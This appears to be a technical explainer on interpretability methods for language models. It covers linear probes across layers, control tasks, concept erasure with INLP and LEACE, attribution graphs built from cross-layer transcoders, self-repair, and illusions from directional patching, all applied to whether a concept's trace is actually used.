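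Guessing would be right half the time. With made-up accuracies, the results at layer 20 might look like this:

| Fixed probe from layer 8 | New probe at layer 20 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 95% | The concept is still readable along the old direction |
| 75% | 95% | Part of the old direction remains, or other features interfere with it |
| 52% | 95% | The concept is readable, but its direction has moved |
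| 52% | 51% | The concept is no longer linearly readable at this token |

The fixed probe should not do much better than the new one, because training the new probe could have produced the same w and b. If the fixed probe does do much better, the new one has probably overfitted. With 1,500 passages and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

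A fixed probe can also fail when the direction has not changed. Suppose that at layer 8, w·h is 3 for car passages and 0 for all others, so b is −1.5. If a later layer adds 2 to w·h for every passage, the values become 5 and 2, and the probe classifies every passage as a car passage. Its accuracy drops to 50 per cent, even though the two values are still 3 apart. One can either refit only b or replace accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a random car passage scores higher than a random other passage, which is still 1 here.

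Interference from other features can also lower a fixed probe's accuracy. Suppose the two groups' average readings stay 3 apart, but features that later layers write raise the standard deviation within each group from 1 to 5. If the readings in each group follow a bell curve, the fixed probe's accuracy falls from 93 to 62 per cent. A new probe can do better if its weights avoid the interfering features. To distinguish interference from a change in the concept's direction, the researcher can measure the average difference between the two groups along the old w. The difference would still be about 3 in this example, but close to zero if the concept had moved to a perpendicular direction.

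### A preference that keeps its direction

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used both kinds of probe to study how much Gemma-3-27B prefers a task. They repeatedly had the model choose which of two tasks to complete, and calculated a score for each task from the choices. They then trained linear probes to predict these scores from the activation at the token that ends the user's message.

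They measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual scores. Adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the correlation, so a wrong offset alone cannot make a fixed probe fail this test.

The new probes already reached a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2. The correlation rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, with a peak of 0.825 at layer 32, and then declined slowly through layer 59, the last one tested. No single layer stood out as the place where the preference appeared.

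The fixed probes, unlike the new ones, showed a division between early and late layers. A probe trained at any layer from 26 onwards worked well throughout that range, but early probes did poorly on late activations, and late probes did poorly on early ones. The vectors of probes from layers 29 to 59 had cosine similarities of at least 0.5 with one another and were nearly perpendicular to those from layers 2 to 17. With only a probe from layer 8, the preference would therefore have seemed to vanish by layer 32, although it was easier to read there.

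Gilg and colleagues describe the preference vector as one axis that stays stable across most of the network. That seems right for the later layers. Probes on the early layers may have picked up something else that helps to predict preferences, such as the topic of the task, so it is unclear whether one feature changed direction between layers or a different feature replaced it.

### Where concepts become readable

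Alain and Bengio used linear probes to study neural networks layer by layer in 2016, well before today's language models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, cite them for the argument that probes should be simple, because the aim is to find information that is easy to access. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues studied BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. They found that earlier layers mostly represent grammar and later ones meaning, the same order as in a traditional language-processing pipeline.

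In more recent studies too, concepts are often easiest to read before the end of the model. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports more than 54,000 probing evaluations, including some on Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with multilingual benchmark tasks. Probes worked best around 70 per cent of the way through the Qwen3 models and about halfway through the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

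Accuracy also depended on the place within a layer. Probes on the output of a layer's second normalisation step consistently did better than probes on the residual stream after the layer. Choosing both the layer and the place well raised accuracy by up to 4 percentage points, so a small difference between two studies may come from probing different layers or different places within them. These results are averages on benchmark tasks and could hide large differences between individual concepts.

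Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, looks at seven individual concepts in 35 models, using 250 pairs of passages per concept. The study replaces probe accuracy with a separation score that requires no training:

S = ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖ / √(½(v₊ + v₋))

Here h̄₊ and h̄₋ are again the two average activations, and v₊ and v₋ are the variances within each group of passages, summed over all dimensions. If the averages are 6 apart and each group has a total variance of 100, S is 0.6. S can fall even when a probe would work as well as before. For example, if added variance in directions unrelated to the concept quadruples the total, S halves, but a probe that ignores those directions stays as accurate.

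In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the main peak for negation is at layer 13. Temporal order, certainty, moral valence, sentiment and causation peak between layers 21 and 25, and credibility peaks at layer 45. But a concept often has several peaks. In the 24-layer model Pythia-1.4B, temporal order peaks at layer 4 and again at layer 12. Across 34 cases with several peaks, the average cosine between the directions at the shallow and deep peaks was only 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. A fixed probe from the shallow peak would therefore often do poorly at the deep one.

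A test did not support Henry's expectation that the shallow peaks reflect individual words, such as "reliable" or "dubious" for credibility, and the deep peaks reflect context. The directions at both kinds of peak had cosine similarities of only about 0.02 with the embeddings of such words. In the companion study of concept directions, Henry also notes that the separation can peak while the direction is still changing from layer to layer, so the best layer for reading a concept may be a poor layer from which to take a fixed probe.

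If concepts became readable in a characteristic order, different models should agree on that order. The first version of the preprint reported such agreement, with a median rank correlation of 0.473 between each model's order and the consensus. Henry recalculated the median for the second version and got 0.05, which is no better than chance. The order depends heavily on which peak is counted as a concept's main one. Choosing the tallest peak, instead of using a composite score, raises the median to 0.43.

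The results confirmed none of the seven predictions that Henry made in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the passages, so the results may partly reflect how that model portrays the concepts.

### Why a concept can become easier to read

A new probe often does better at layer 20 than at layer 8. This seems to conflict with a basic result in information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let Hₖ be the activations at all token positions after layer k, and Z the label, such as "car" or "not car". Since the model computes Hₖ₊₁ from Hₖ alone,

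I(Hₖ₊₁; Z) ≤ I(Hₖ; Z)

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. No layer can add information about the input that the layer before lacked.

A layer can, however, make the information easier to read. Suppose x₁ is 1 if a review calls a car "good" and −1 if it calls it "bad", and x₂ is −1 if the word "not" comes first and 1 otherwise. The review is positive when the two have the same sign:

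| Review | x₁ | x₂ | Positive? | Output of the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a good car" | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| "not a good car" | 1 | −1 | No | 0 |
| "a bad car" | −1 | 1 | No | 0 |
| "not a bad car" | −1 | −1 | Yes | 1 |

If all four reviews are equally common, the average of (x₁, x₂) is (0, 0) for both positive and negative reviews. A linear probe trained in the usual way on x₁ and x₂ learns nothing from this, even though the two numbers together fully determine the answer. An MLP with two neurons can compute

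ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1)

which is 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones. The layer has added no information, but a linear probe now works perfectly.

A probe's accuracy measures how accessible a concept is, but it is a poor measure of how much the model knows about it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) describes two proposals that take this into account. Pimentel and colleagues suggest asking how easy a property is to extract. Voita and Titov count the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, so a representation scores worse if it needs a complicated probe.

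If both probes for "car" fail at layer 16 but a new probe works at layer 20, the inequality implies that the information was already somewhere in the model at layer 16. It may have been in a non-linear form, or at a different token.

That second possibility exists because the inequality applies to all positions together. A single position can gain information through attention, as "it" does when a head copies information from "Ferrari". *What are They Thinking?* (2026) shows this gain in Llama-3-8B for four concepts, including ambition. Probes on a passage's final token were close to 50 per cent accurate at the embedding layer, where the vector depends only on that token, and well above 50 per cent at all later layers.

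For ambition, the researchers also trained probes on the average over all tokens. These did better than the final-token probes at most layers, but the gap narrowed in deeper layers, as one would expect if attention gradually moves the information to the end of the passage. A position can also lose information, as the last token of a name did in the token-erasure experiments.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

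A probe with enough training data might learn to classify the examples even if the model does not represent the concept. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks. They worked with ELMo, an older language model that uses recurrent layers instead of attention, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps in every sentence. The word "car" might always have label 17. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They then calculated

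selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows some of their results in per cent. The control accuracy for layer 2 follows from the other two numbers.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
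| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The larger MLP probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task but far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The comparison between layers matters more for carry-over. Probes were slightly less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1, but clearly more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes memorise more easily on layer 1 because word identity is easier to access there.

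A probe trained to detect cars at layer 8 might only learn a list of words such as "Ferrari" and "taxi". If later layers overwrite the words' identities, the probe's accuracy would fall there even if the model still represented the concept perfectly. Testing the probe on passages whose car words did not occur in training would help rule out that it had learned only a word list.

High accuracy on a control task can partly reflect what is in the activations, because each random label depends on the word and the model represents the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. It tested a different kind of probe, which reached 74.5 per cent on a control task of this type. That probe had the lowest selectivity score in the comparison, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective.

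Barez and colleagues still treat low selectivity as a warning that a probe may have exploited something irrelevant. For whole passages, a useful control has to preserve whatever the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position.

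One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for "car" could shuffle the labels among passages from the same website, to check that the probe does not simply detect motoring sites.

### Is the probe following a correlated concept?

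Passages about cars also mention roads, engines and garages, and a probe for cars may detect any of these instead. Gilg and colleagues faced the same problem, because the topic of a task is a good predictor of whether the model will like it. They trained the probe on all topics but one and tested it on the remaining one. In their main test, the correlation fell only from 0.867 to 0.834. The probe also did better than one trained on the output of a separate text encoder, which represents the content of the task but not the model's preferences.

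They then removed the probe's direction from the activations at layer 32, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. On familiar topics, the new probes were nearly as accurate as the original. On topics left out of training, their predictions' correlation with preferences fell sharply after the first removal. Many directions therefore predict preferences indirectly, through the topic, but only the first generalises to new topics.

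This is a serious problem for the retrained probes in the car test, because a new probe could still score well by detecting "road" and "engine" even if a later layer had erased the car feature completely. The researcher would have to test every new probe on subjects that were not in its training passages, such as car insurance if those passages were all about driving.

The choice of examples can also change which concept the probe detects. Henry had people check a related set of passages, in which the pairs for moral valence mostly contrasted good with bad instead of moral with non-moral content. The raters found none of ten such pairs clean. A probe could separate these passages perfectly without measuring whether a text raises a moral issue.

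### Removing what the probe reads

Even a probe that reads the right concept may read something that later layers ignore. Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing a property from BERT's activations and checking whether the model still predicted words correctly. They call the method amnesic probing. It trains a linear probe with vector w and removes the component along w:

h′ = h − (w·h)w / ‖w‖²

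Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) then trains another probe on h′ and removes that direction too, repeating until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Any large change to the activations can do damage, so the researchers compared the result with that of removing the same number of random directions.

The table shows the results for the last layer, in per cent. Before any removal, BERT got about 94 per cent of the words right. The words were visible to the model in this experiment.

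| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase quite well, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much removal mattered. The phrase information at the last layer could be left over from earlier processing. With the words hidden, removing a property had the largest effect in the middle layers.

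The method is least convincing for grammatical relations, where it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. The researchers gave the labels back to the model as an extra input and trained it to use them, but accuracy recovered only to 73.8 per cent, so much of the damage must have come from losing other information.

Elazar and colleagues also removed a property at one layer and trained new probes at the layers after it. When the words were visible, removing part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered later probe accuracy by only 6 to 13 points. Removing it in the second half of the model lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. So later layers can recover much of what is missing, either by working it out again from the word or by using non-linear information that the removal left behind. When the words were hidden, removal at the second layer was much harder to undo, and later probes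 reached only 33 to 42 per cent accuracy.

A successful new probe for "car" at layer 20 is therefore weak evidence that the concept survived from layer 8.

The layers where a probe can read a concept are also not necessarily the layers where the concept matters. When the input words were visible, probes read part of speech with over 80 per cent accuracy at every layer of BERT, but removing that information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. The pipeline account of Tenney and colleagues places part of speech in the earlier layers, although they studied a larger version of BERT.

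### Erasing less

INLP removes many more directions than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear probe trained with a standard (convex) loss can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. To erase "car", it is enough to make the average for car passages equal to the average for all others. For a concept with two classes, the LEACE formula amounts to

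h′ = h − sd, with s = u·(h − h̄) / (u·d)

where d is the difference between the two class averages, h̄ is the overall average, and u is a vector for reading the concept that takes correlations between coordinates into account. The method estimates how strongly each passage expresses the concept and subtracts that much of d. Of all the linear edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the activations least.

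When the researchers repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 classes, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. With LEACE, the effect of removing part of speech was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11, but with INLP it was largest at layer 6. A layer can therefore seem to use a concept when the effect actually comes from removing too many dimensions.

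Because LEACE does little damage, it can erase a concept at every layer in a single run, which the researchers call concept scrubbing. They fit the eraser at the first layer, apply it, compute the next layer from the edited activations, and fit the next eraser there. This removes any linear form of the concept that later layers recompute. The table shows the prediction error, in bits per byte of text, after scrubbing part of speech. SAL is an older method that also equalises the averages but makes larger edits.

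| Model | No change | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Random removal had almost no effect, so these models seem to rely on linearly readable information about part of speech. How much they rely on it is less certain. Predicting tokens from their overall frequency, without any context, would give an error of 2.66 for the Pythia models, and the scrubbed Pythia 12B did worse than that. Losing part-of-speech information should not by itself cause so large an error, and some of the damage probably comes from pushing the model into states that did not occur in training.

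LEACE also leaves non-linear information in place. In the car review example, positive and negative reviews already have the same average, so LEACE would change nothing, and the next MLP could still compute whether a review is positive. *LEACE* suggests that there is probably no general method for erasing non-linear information without destroying other things.

Some linear information can also survive. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under the AUROC when the two groups have equal averages. Suppose the reading along some direction is 1 for three quarters of the car passages, −3 for the other quarter, and 0 for all non-car passages. Both averages are 0, but a random car passage still scores higher than a random non-car passage 75 per cent of the time.

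Even if erasing a concept does no harm, the model may still use it. Gilg and colleagues removed their preference direction at every token, for several choices of layer. Gemma still made the same choice in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs, whereas removing a random direction left only 75 to 96 per cent unchanged. They think the model spreads the choice over enough other directions that it does not need this one, although they cannot rule out that removing one direction out of 5,376 is too small a change. Part-of-speech tags are also far broader than "car", and *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts.

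## What can attribution and intervention show about the use of a trace?

Removing a concept from a whole layer can show that something later depends on it, but not what reads it. Attribution takes one later latent, or one possible next token, and estimates how much each earlier latent contributed to it. Researchers can use these estimates to investigate whether anything at layer 20 reads what a car latent wrote at layer 10.

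### How one latent feeds another

The direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one is

contribution = z × (d·e)

where z is the earlier latent's activation, d is its decoder vector and e is the later latent's encoder vector. Take a car latent with activation 4, whose decoder vector has a dot product of 0.25 with the encoder vector of a garage latent. It contributes 4 × 0.25 = 1.0. If the garage latent needs a total input above 0.8 to activate, the car latent alone is enough. But if a racing latent contributes −0.5 at the same time, the total is only 0.5 and the garage latent stays silent.

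The formula requires a linear path between the two latents, but attention and normalisation are not linear. Researchers therefore run the model on one text, record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and treat them as constants. The example assumes that normalisation leaves the vector's length unchanged. If it shrank the vector to a third of its length, the contribution would be 0.33, too little to activate the garage latent.

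The same calculation works between tokens if attention is held fixed. Suppose a head at "it" gives "Ferrari" an attention weight of 0.6, and its matrices turn d into a vector whose dot product with e is 0.5. The contribution is then 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2.

The MLPs are not linear either. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) handles them with transcoders, sparse dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input. An effect that passes through an MLP can then be traced in two steps, from the car latent to a latent in that MLP's transcoder and from there to the garage latent.

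The dot product d·e is the same for every text, and it does not show use on its own. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuit Tracing* that many of these dot products are misleading, because two latents that are never active together can still have a large one. They checked a sample of connections on about 150 million tokens, and even among the largest positive ones, a significant share joined latents that were never active on the same token. So if a car vector from layer 10 overlaps with an encoder vector at layer 20, the later latent could read it, but may never do so on real text.

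### Latents that write to many layers

Ameisen and colleagues replaced the separate transcoders with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

zₖ = σ(Eₖhₖ)

m̂ₖ = D(1,k)z₁ + D(2,k)z₂ + … + D(k,k)zₖ

Here hₖ is the stream at layer k, m̂ₖ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP, and D(j,k) holds the decoder vectors that map latents from layer j to that output.

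The researchers trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested the 18-layer model on tokens that it had predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. When its largest CLT replaced all the MLPs, the top prediction stayed the same for half of these tokens.

A local replacement model, built for each text, matches the original model more closely. It keeps the original attention patterns and normalisation factors and adds back the CLT's error in each MLP output, so its outputs on that text are identical to the original's. An attribution graph maps this local model, with input tokens, active latents, errors and predicted tokens as nodes and the contributions between them as links. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes but loses 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.

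For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph shows two main routes to "basketball". One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general. The other starts from latents for Jordan and other celebrities and promotes basketball in particular.

### Why a CLT removes chains of duplicates

With a separate transcoder for each layer, attribution graphs contain many near-copies of the same latent. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one seven-step path consisted entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed them into latents at layer 1. On an analogy of this kind, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

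Ameisen and colleagues see these chains as amplification that counteracts dilution, and report that this happens in practice. Each Copenhagen latent in such a chain helps activate the next, so later layers use the earlier trace at least to write it again. If the trace only persisted passively, neither kind of graph would show a chain, because the link between the first latent and its reader already includes the residual connection.

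### Does the graph follow the model's own route?

The shorter CLT graph is easier to understand, but its causal structure differs from the model's. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and then Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other through the layers. The CLT graph shows none of this, so someone relying on it would not expect that removing Copenhagen halfway through the model could also weaken the Copenhagen information that later layers add.

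*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy Boolean logic model, whose true circuit is known, to show that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can rewrite a circuit with many steps as a sum of one-step circuits. The CLT still matches the model's behaviour but leaves out the intermediate steps.

The sparsity penalty can encourage this. In the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, it is

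λ × Σᵢ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖zᵢ)

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of all of latent i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants. Suppose the MLP at layer 10 writes "car", and the MLP at layer 14 reads this and writes "needs fuel". An accurate CLT would have one latent for each step. But a single latent at layer 10 could write both outputs itself. If every activation and decoder vector has length 1 and c = 1, the two latents cost 2 × tanh(1) ≈ 1.52, while the single latent costs tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89. Training would favour the version in which layer 14 never reads the car trace, even though the model depends on it. A CLT graph can therefore understate how much a trace is used.

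*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects more generally that matching outputs tests behaviour, so two different mechanisms that always produce the same output will both pass. Reconstructing the output of every MLP, as a CLT does, is a stricter requirement than matching the final prediction, but the fuel example would satisfy both.

Another check is whether a transcoder responds to small changes in its input as the real MLP does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the two responses for transcoders of three Gemma 3 models. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse set of the MLPs' own neurons. A transcoder's latents may therefore be easier to interpret than neurons but a worse guide to how an MLP would respond to a slightly weaker trace.

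### Testing a graph by perturbation

Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original model. They change a latent's activation, often to the negative of its normal value, and calculate how this would alter the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. They then fix those outputs at the new values and run the rest of the model.

In the basketball example, suppressing either the Jordan latents or the sport latents affected the prediction strongly but the other group much less, as we would expect from two parallel routes. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", suppressing the latents for a final digit of 6 changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from 95 to 98 but mostly didn't affect the latents for the approximate size of the sum.

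In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers removed each latent in the graph, one at a time. The rank correlation between a latent's influence in the graph and its measured effect on later latents was 0.72. Part of this agreement is automatic. If latent A contributes 1.0 to latent B, removing A necessarily lowers B's input by 1.0, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they get such direct effects "for free". The more informative question is whether the change in B then affects a later latent C and the prediction.

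The graphs also become less reliable across more layers. When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the resulting changes in their activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. A graph is therefore better evidence about a trace first used at layer 11 than about one first used at layer 20.

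Setting a latent to zero often did not change the prediction, so the researchers used negative multiples of its normal activation. They also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. These choices are reasonable for testing whether the trace has any influence, but they make it hard to say how much it matters at its normal strength.

### What the graphs leave out

The corrections that make the local model exact appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node contributes to later latents, but nothing leads into it, so one cannot trace it back further. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model refusing a garbled request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and they could not find the origin of the refusal.

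Error nodes matter on ordinary text too. For one short prompt, 61 per cent of the influence on the prediction could be traced back to the input tokens with a CLT, and 37 per cent with separate transcoders. If the CLT has no good latent for part of the car feature, that part's influence is in the error nodes.

The graph also leaves out why an attention head attended to a position, although it includes what the head copied from there. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph correctly traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the head found that word because "Aunt" came before it. A car trace whose only role is to help a head find "Ferrari" would therefore look unused. The perturbation tests cannot correct this, because they also keep the attention patterns fixed.

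Attribution graphs also leave out inactive latents by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar people and things suppress latents that lead the model to say it can't answer. Similarly, a car trace might matter at the word "jaguar" because it keeps an animal latent from activating, but the graph would not show this unless a researcher added the inactive latent.

### Sparse feature circuits and crosscoders

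Sparse feature circuits, an earlier method by Marks and colleagues, use separate SAEs for the residual stream and for the outputs of attention and MLP blocks. Each circuit describes a task, such as making a verb agree with its subject, rather than a single text. The method estimates each latent's effect from the gradient, which measures how much the result changes when the latent's activation changes slightly. Here too, error nodes hold whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct.

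With separate SAEs, a persistent feature appears again at every layer, so finding car latents at every layer from 10 to 20 would not mean that the layers in between use the feature.

To score a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with its average activation and calculate

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m is a measure of success, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form, and "empty" means that they have replaced every node. Shi and colleagues point out that the circuits Marks and colleagues actually interpret have a faithfulness of only 0.21. If the whole model preferred the correct form by 5 and the empty circuit by 1, such a circuit would reach just 1.84. It may contain real steps, but most of the performance comes from elsewhere.

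Standard crosscoders are less suited to tracing causes because each latent reads from all the layers. Its activation can depend on both layer 10 and layer 20, so it is unclear which of two latents came first. Shi and colleagues describe causal variants that avoid this problem by having each latent read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses the standard kind and examines only how many latents it takes to explain the input to one MLP neuron. A latent's contribution is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the neuron's input weights. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the largest contribution averaged only 30 per cent of the total in absolute value.

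The researchers then kept only the largest contributor at each neuron, separately for every token. In the second layer, this preserved 10 per cent of the performance that the full set of latents recovered. The figure rose to 63 per cent when they trained the crosscoder with a penalty on all contributions except the largest. The underlying model was the same, so whether one latent seems to drive a neuron depends heavily on how the crosscoder was trained. Even with all its latents, the crosscoder recovered more than 90 per cent of performance in the first layer but only 13 per cent in the last, which makes it a poor basis for claims about traces in late layers.

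### Removing an output after its first reader

One can also test for use without a dictionary. If layer 11 reads layer 10's output, one can subtract that output from the residual stream right after layer 11 has read it. If the predictions stay the same, nothing after layer 11 needed the output to remain in the stream.

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, did this with small transformers that sort numbers. Each model has two layers with one attention head each. It reads a list of 16 or 32 different numbers and then writes them out from smallest to largest. Of 40 trained models, 17 needed both attention blocks. In these models, the final stream is the embedding plus the outputs of two attention blocks (a₁ and a₂) and two MLPs (m₁ and m₂). The researchers removed one output at a time and checked on 500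 random lists how often the prediction stayed the same:

| Output removed | When | Models | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attention, a₁ | After the first MLP has read it | All 17 | At least 98.5% |
| First MLP, m₁ | Just before the final readout | 12 of 17 | At least 91% |
| First MLP, m₁ | Just before the final readout | The other 5 | 2–47% |

The first attention block's output is the clearest case so far of a trace that remains after its use has ended. No model could sort without it, but once the first MLP has used it, the copy in the residual stream is hardly needed. The copy stays there anyway, so a probe on the final stream might still detect it.

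The results for m₁ show that the same kind of trace can be unused in one model and necessary in another. All 17 models have the same design and do the same task. Four of the five that still needed m₁ at the end had the largest vocabulary, 1,024 numbers, and the fifth had 512. In the other 12, the second layer apparently supplied everything the readout needed.

Tests on random lists can miss a rare use of a trace. In a separate experiment, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first attention block to attend to a chosen number, but only along the route that bypasses the second attention block. This could often change the answer when the correct next number was just 1 higher than the current one, but almost never when the gap was 20 or more. If a test used lists with mostly large gaps, this route could easily appear to do nothing.

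The removal test would be harder to run on "car" in a language model, because many components may read the feature at different layers. The researcher would also have to decide what to remove. If layer 10 writes 3c and layer 14 adds another 2c, subtracting 3c after layer 14 removes only the original contribution. Deleting everything along c removes all 5c, including the 2c that layer 14 computed. The first edit tests whether the model's output depends on what remains from layer 10, and the second tests whether it depends on the direction at all.

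### When later layers compensate

Removing a trace may have little effect because other components make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Suppose a car trace raises the score of "garage" by 2.0. When a researcher removes it, a previously inactive backup component adds 1.4, so the score drops by only 0.6. Judging the trace by this drop would underestimate its importance in an ordinary run.

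One can measure the compensation by removing the trace twice, once with all later components fixed at their original outputs and once with the model running freely. The score drops by 2.0 in the first run and by 0.6 in the second, so the later components' response recovered 1.4. Fixing only a few known backup components is unlikely to be enough, because the neurons that compensated for removing an attention head in Pythia-160M varied from token to token.

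Erasure can produce the same difference, as in GELU-4L. If a car trace adds 2.0 and an eraser that reads it subtracts 1.4, removing the trace also stops the eraser, so the net drop is again 0.6. The two cases differ in the ordinary run, where an eraser already writes its −1.4 but a backup writes nothing until the trace is removed.

### When a patch activates a dormant direction

Interventions can also make an unused trace look important, for example when a researcher patches a single direction in an activation instead of the whole activation.

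Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors. The reading along u is 1 for passages about cars and −1 for all others, but no later component uses u, so it is an idle trace. Later components use v, and each unit along it raises the score of "garage" by 3. But v is dormant, because the reading along it is 0 on every normal passage.

The researcher patches the direction p = (u + v)/√2, which a probe might well have found, since it separates the two kinds of passage perfectly. The activation is −u for the passage without a car and u for the one with a car, so their readings along p are −1/√2 and 1/√2. Replacing the first reading with the second adds √2p, which equals u + v:

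−u + (u + v) = v

The patched activation lies entirely along v, and the score of "garage" rises by 3. Half of p carries information that the model doesn't use, and the other half normally carries no information, yet this result makes it look as if the model uses p to represent cars.

| What the researcher replaces | New activation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the part along u | u | 0 |
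| Only the part along v | −u | 0 |
| Only the part along p | v | 3 |
| The whole activation | u | 0 |

The last row reveals the illusion. If patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, the patch has probably produced a state that never occurs in normal use. It also helps to check whether readings like the new one along v ever appear in real text.

Steering with latents carries a similar risk. Ameisen and colleagues set latents to negative multiples of their normal activation, or added latents at well above their typical strength, which may have activated directions that are usually inactive.

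### What would count as evidence of use?

Amnesic probing and the feature-flow deactivation test both show that something downstream changes when an earlier representation is missing. To show that the model uses the trace at layer 20 in particular, one has to separate that trace from layer 10's other downstream effects, which requires a removal and a restoration.

Suppose we delete the car feature right after layer 10, and the score of "garage" falls from 5 to 3. We then repeat the run with the same deletion, but restore the trace at layer 20, only in the input to that layer's MLP and at the strength it had in the normal run. If the score rises to 4.2, the trace in that input accounts for 1.2 of the 2 points lost, or 60 per cent. Because the test runs the trace through the model's own MLP, the arithmetic of a dictionary does not determine the result in advance.

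Several controls would make the result more convincing. Restoring a random direction of the same length, or a related feature such as "road", should recover much less. Swapping the trace from a passage without a car into an otherwise normal run should lower the score. The effect should also appear on passages that the researcher did not use to find the direction.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. If restoring the trace at layer 20 changes nothing, the trace might still be used by an attention head, a later layer or a component that uses it only on rare inputs. The evidence that a trace is unused gets stronger if removing it from the inputs of more components, and on more kinds of text, also has no effect. We can test nearly all the components and inputs in a two-layer sorting model, but a large language model has far too many.
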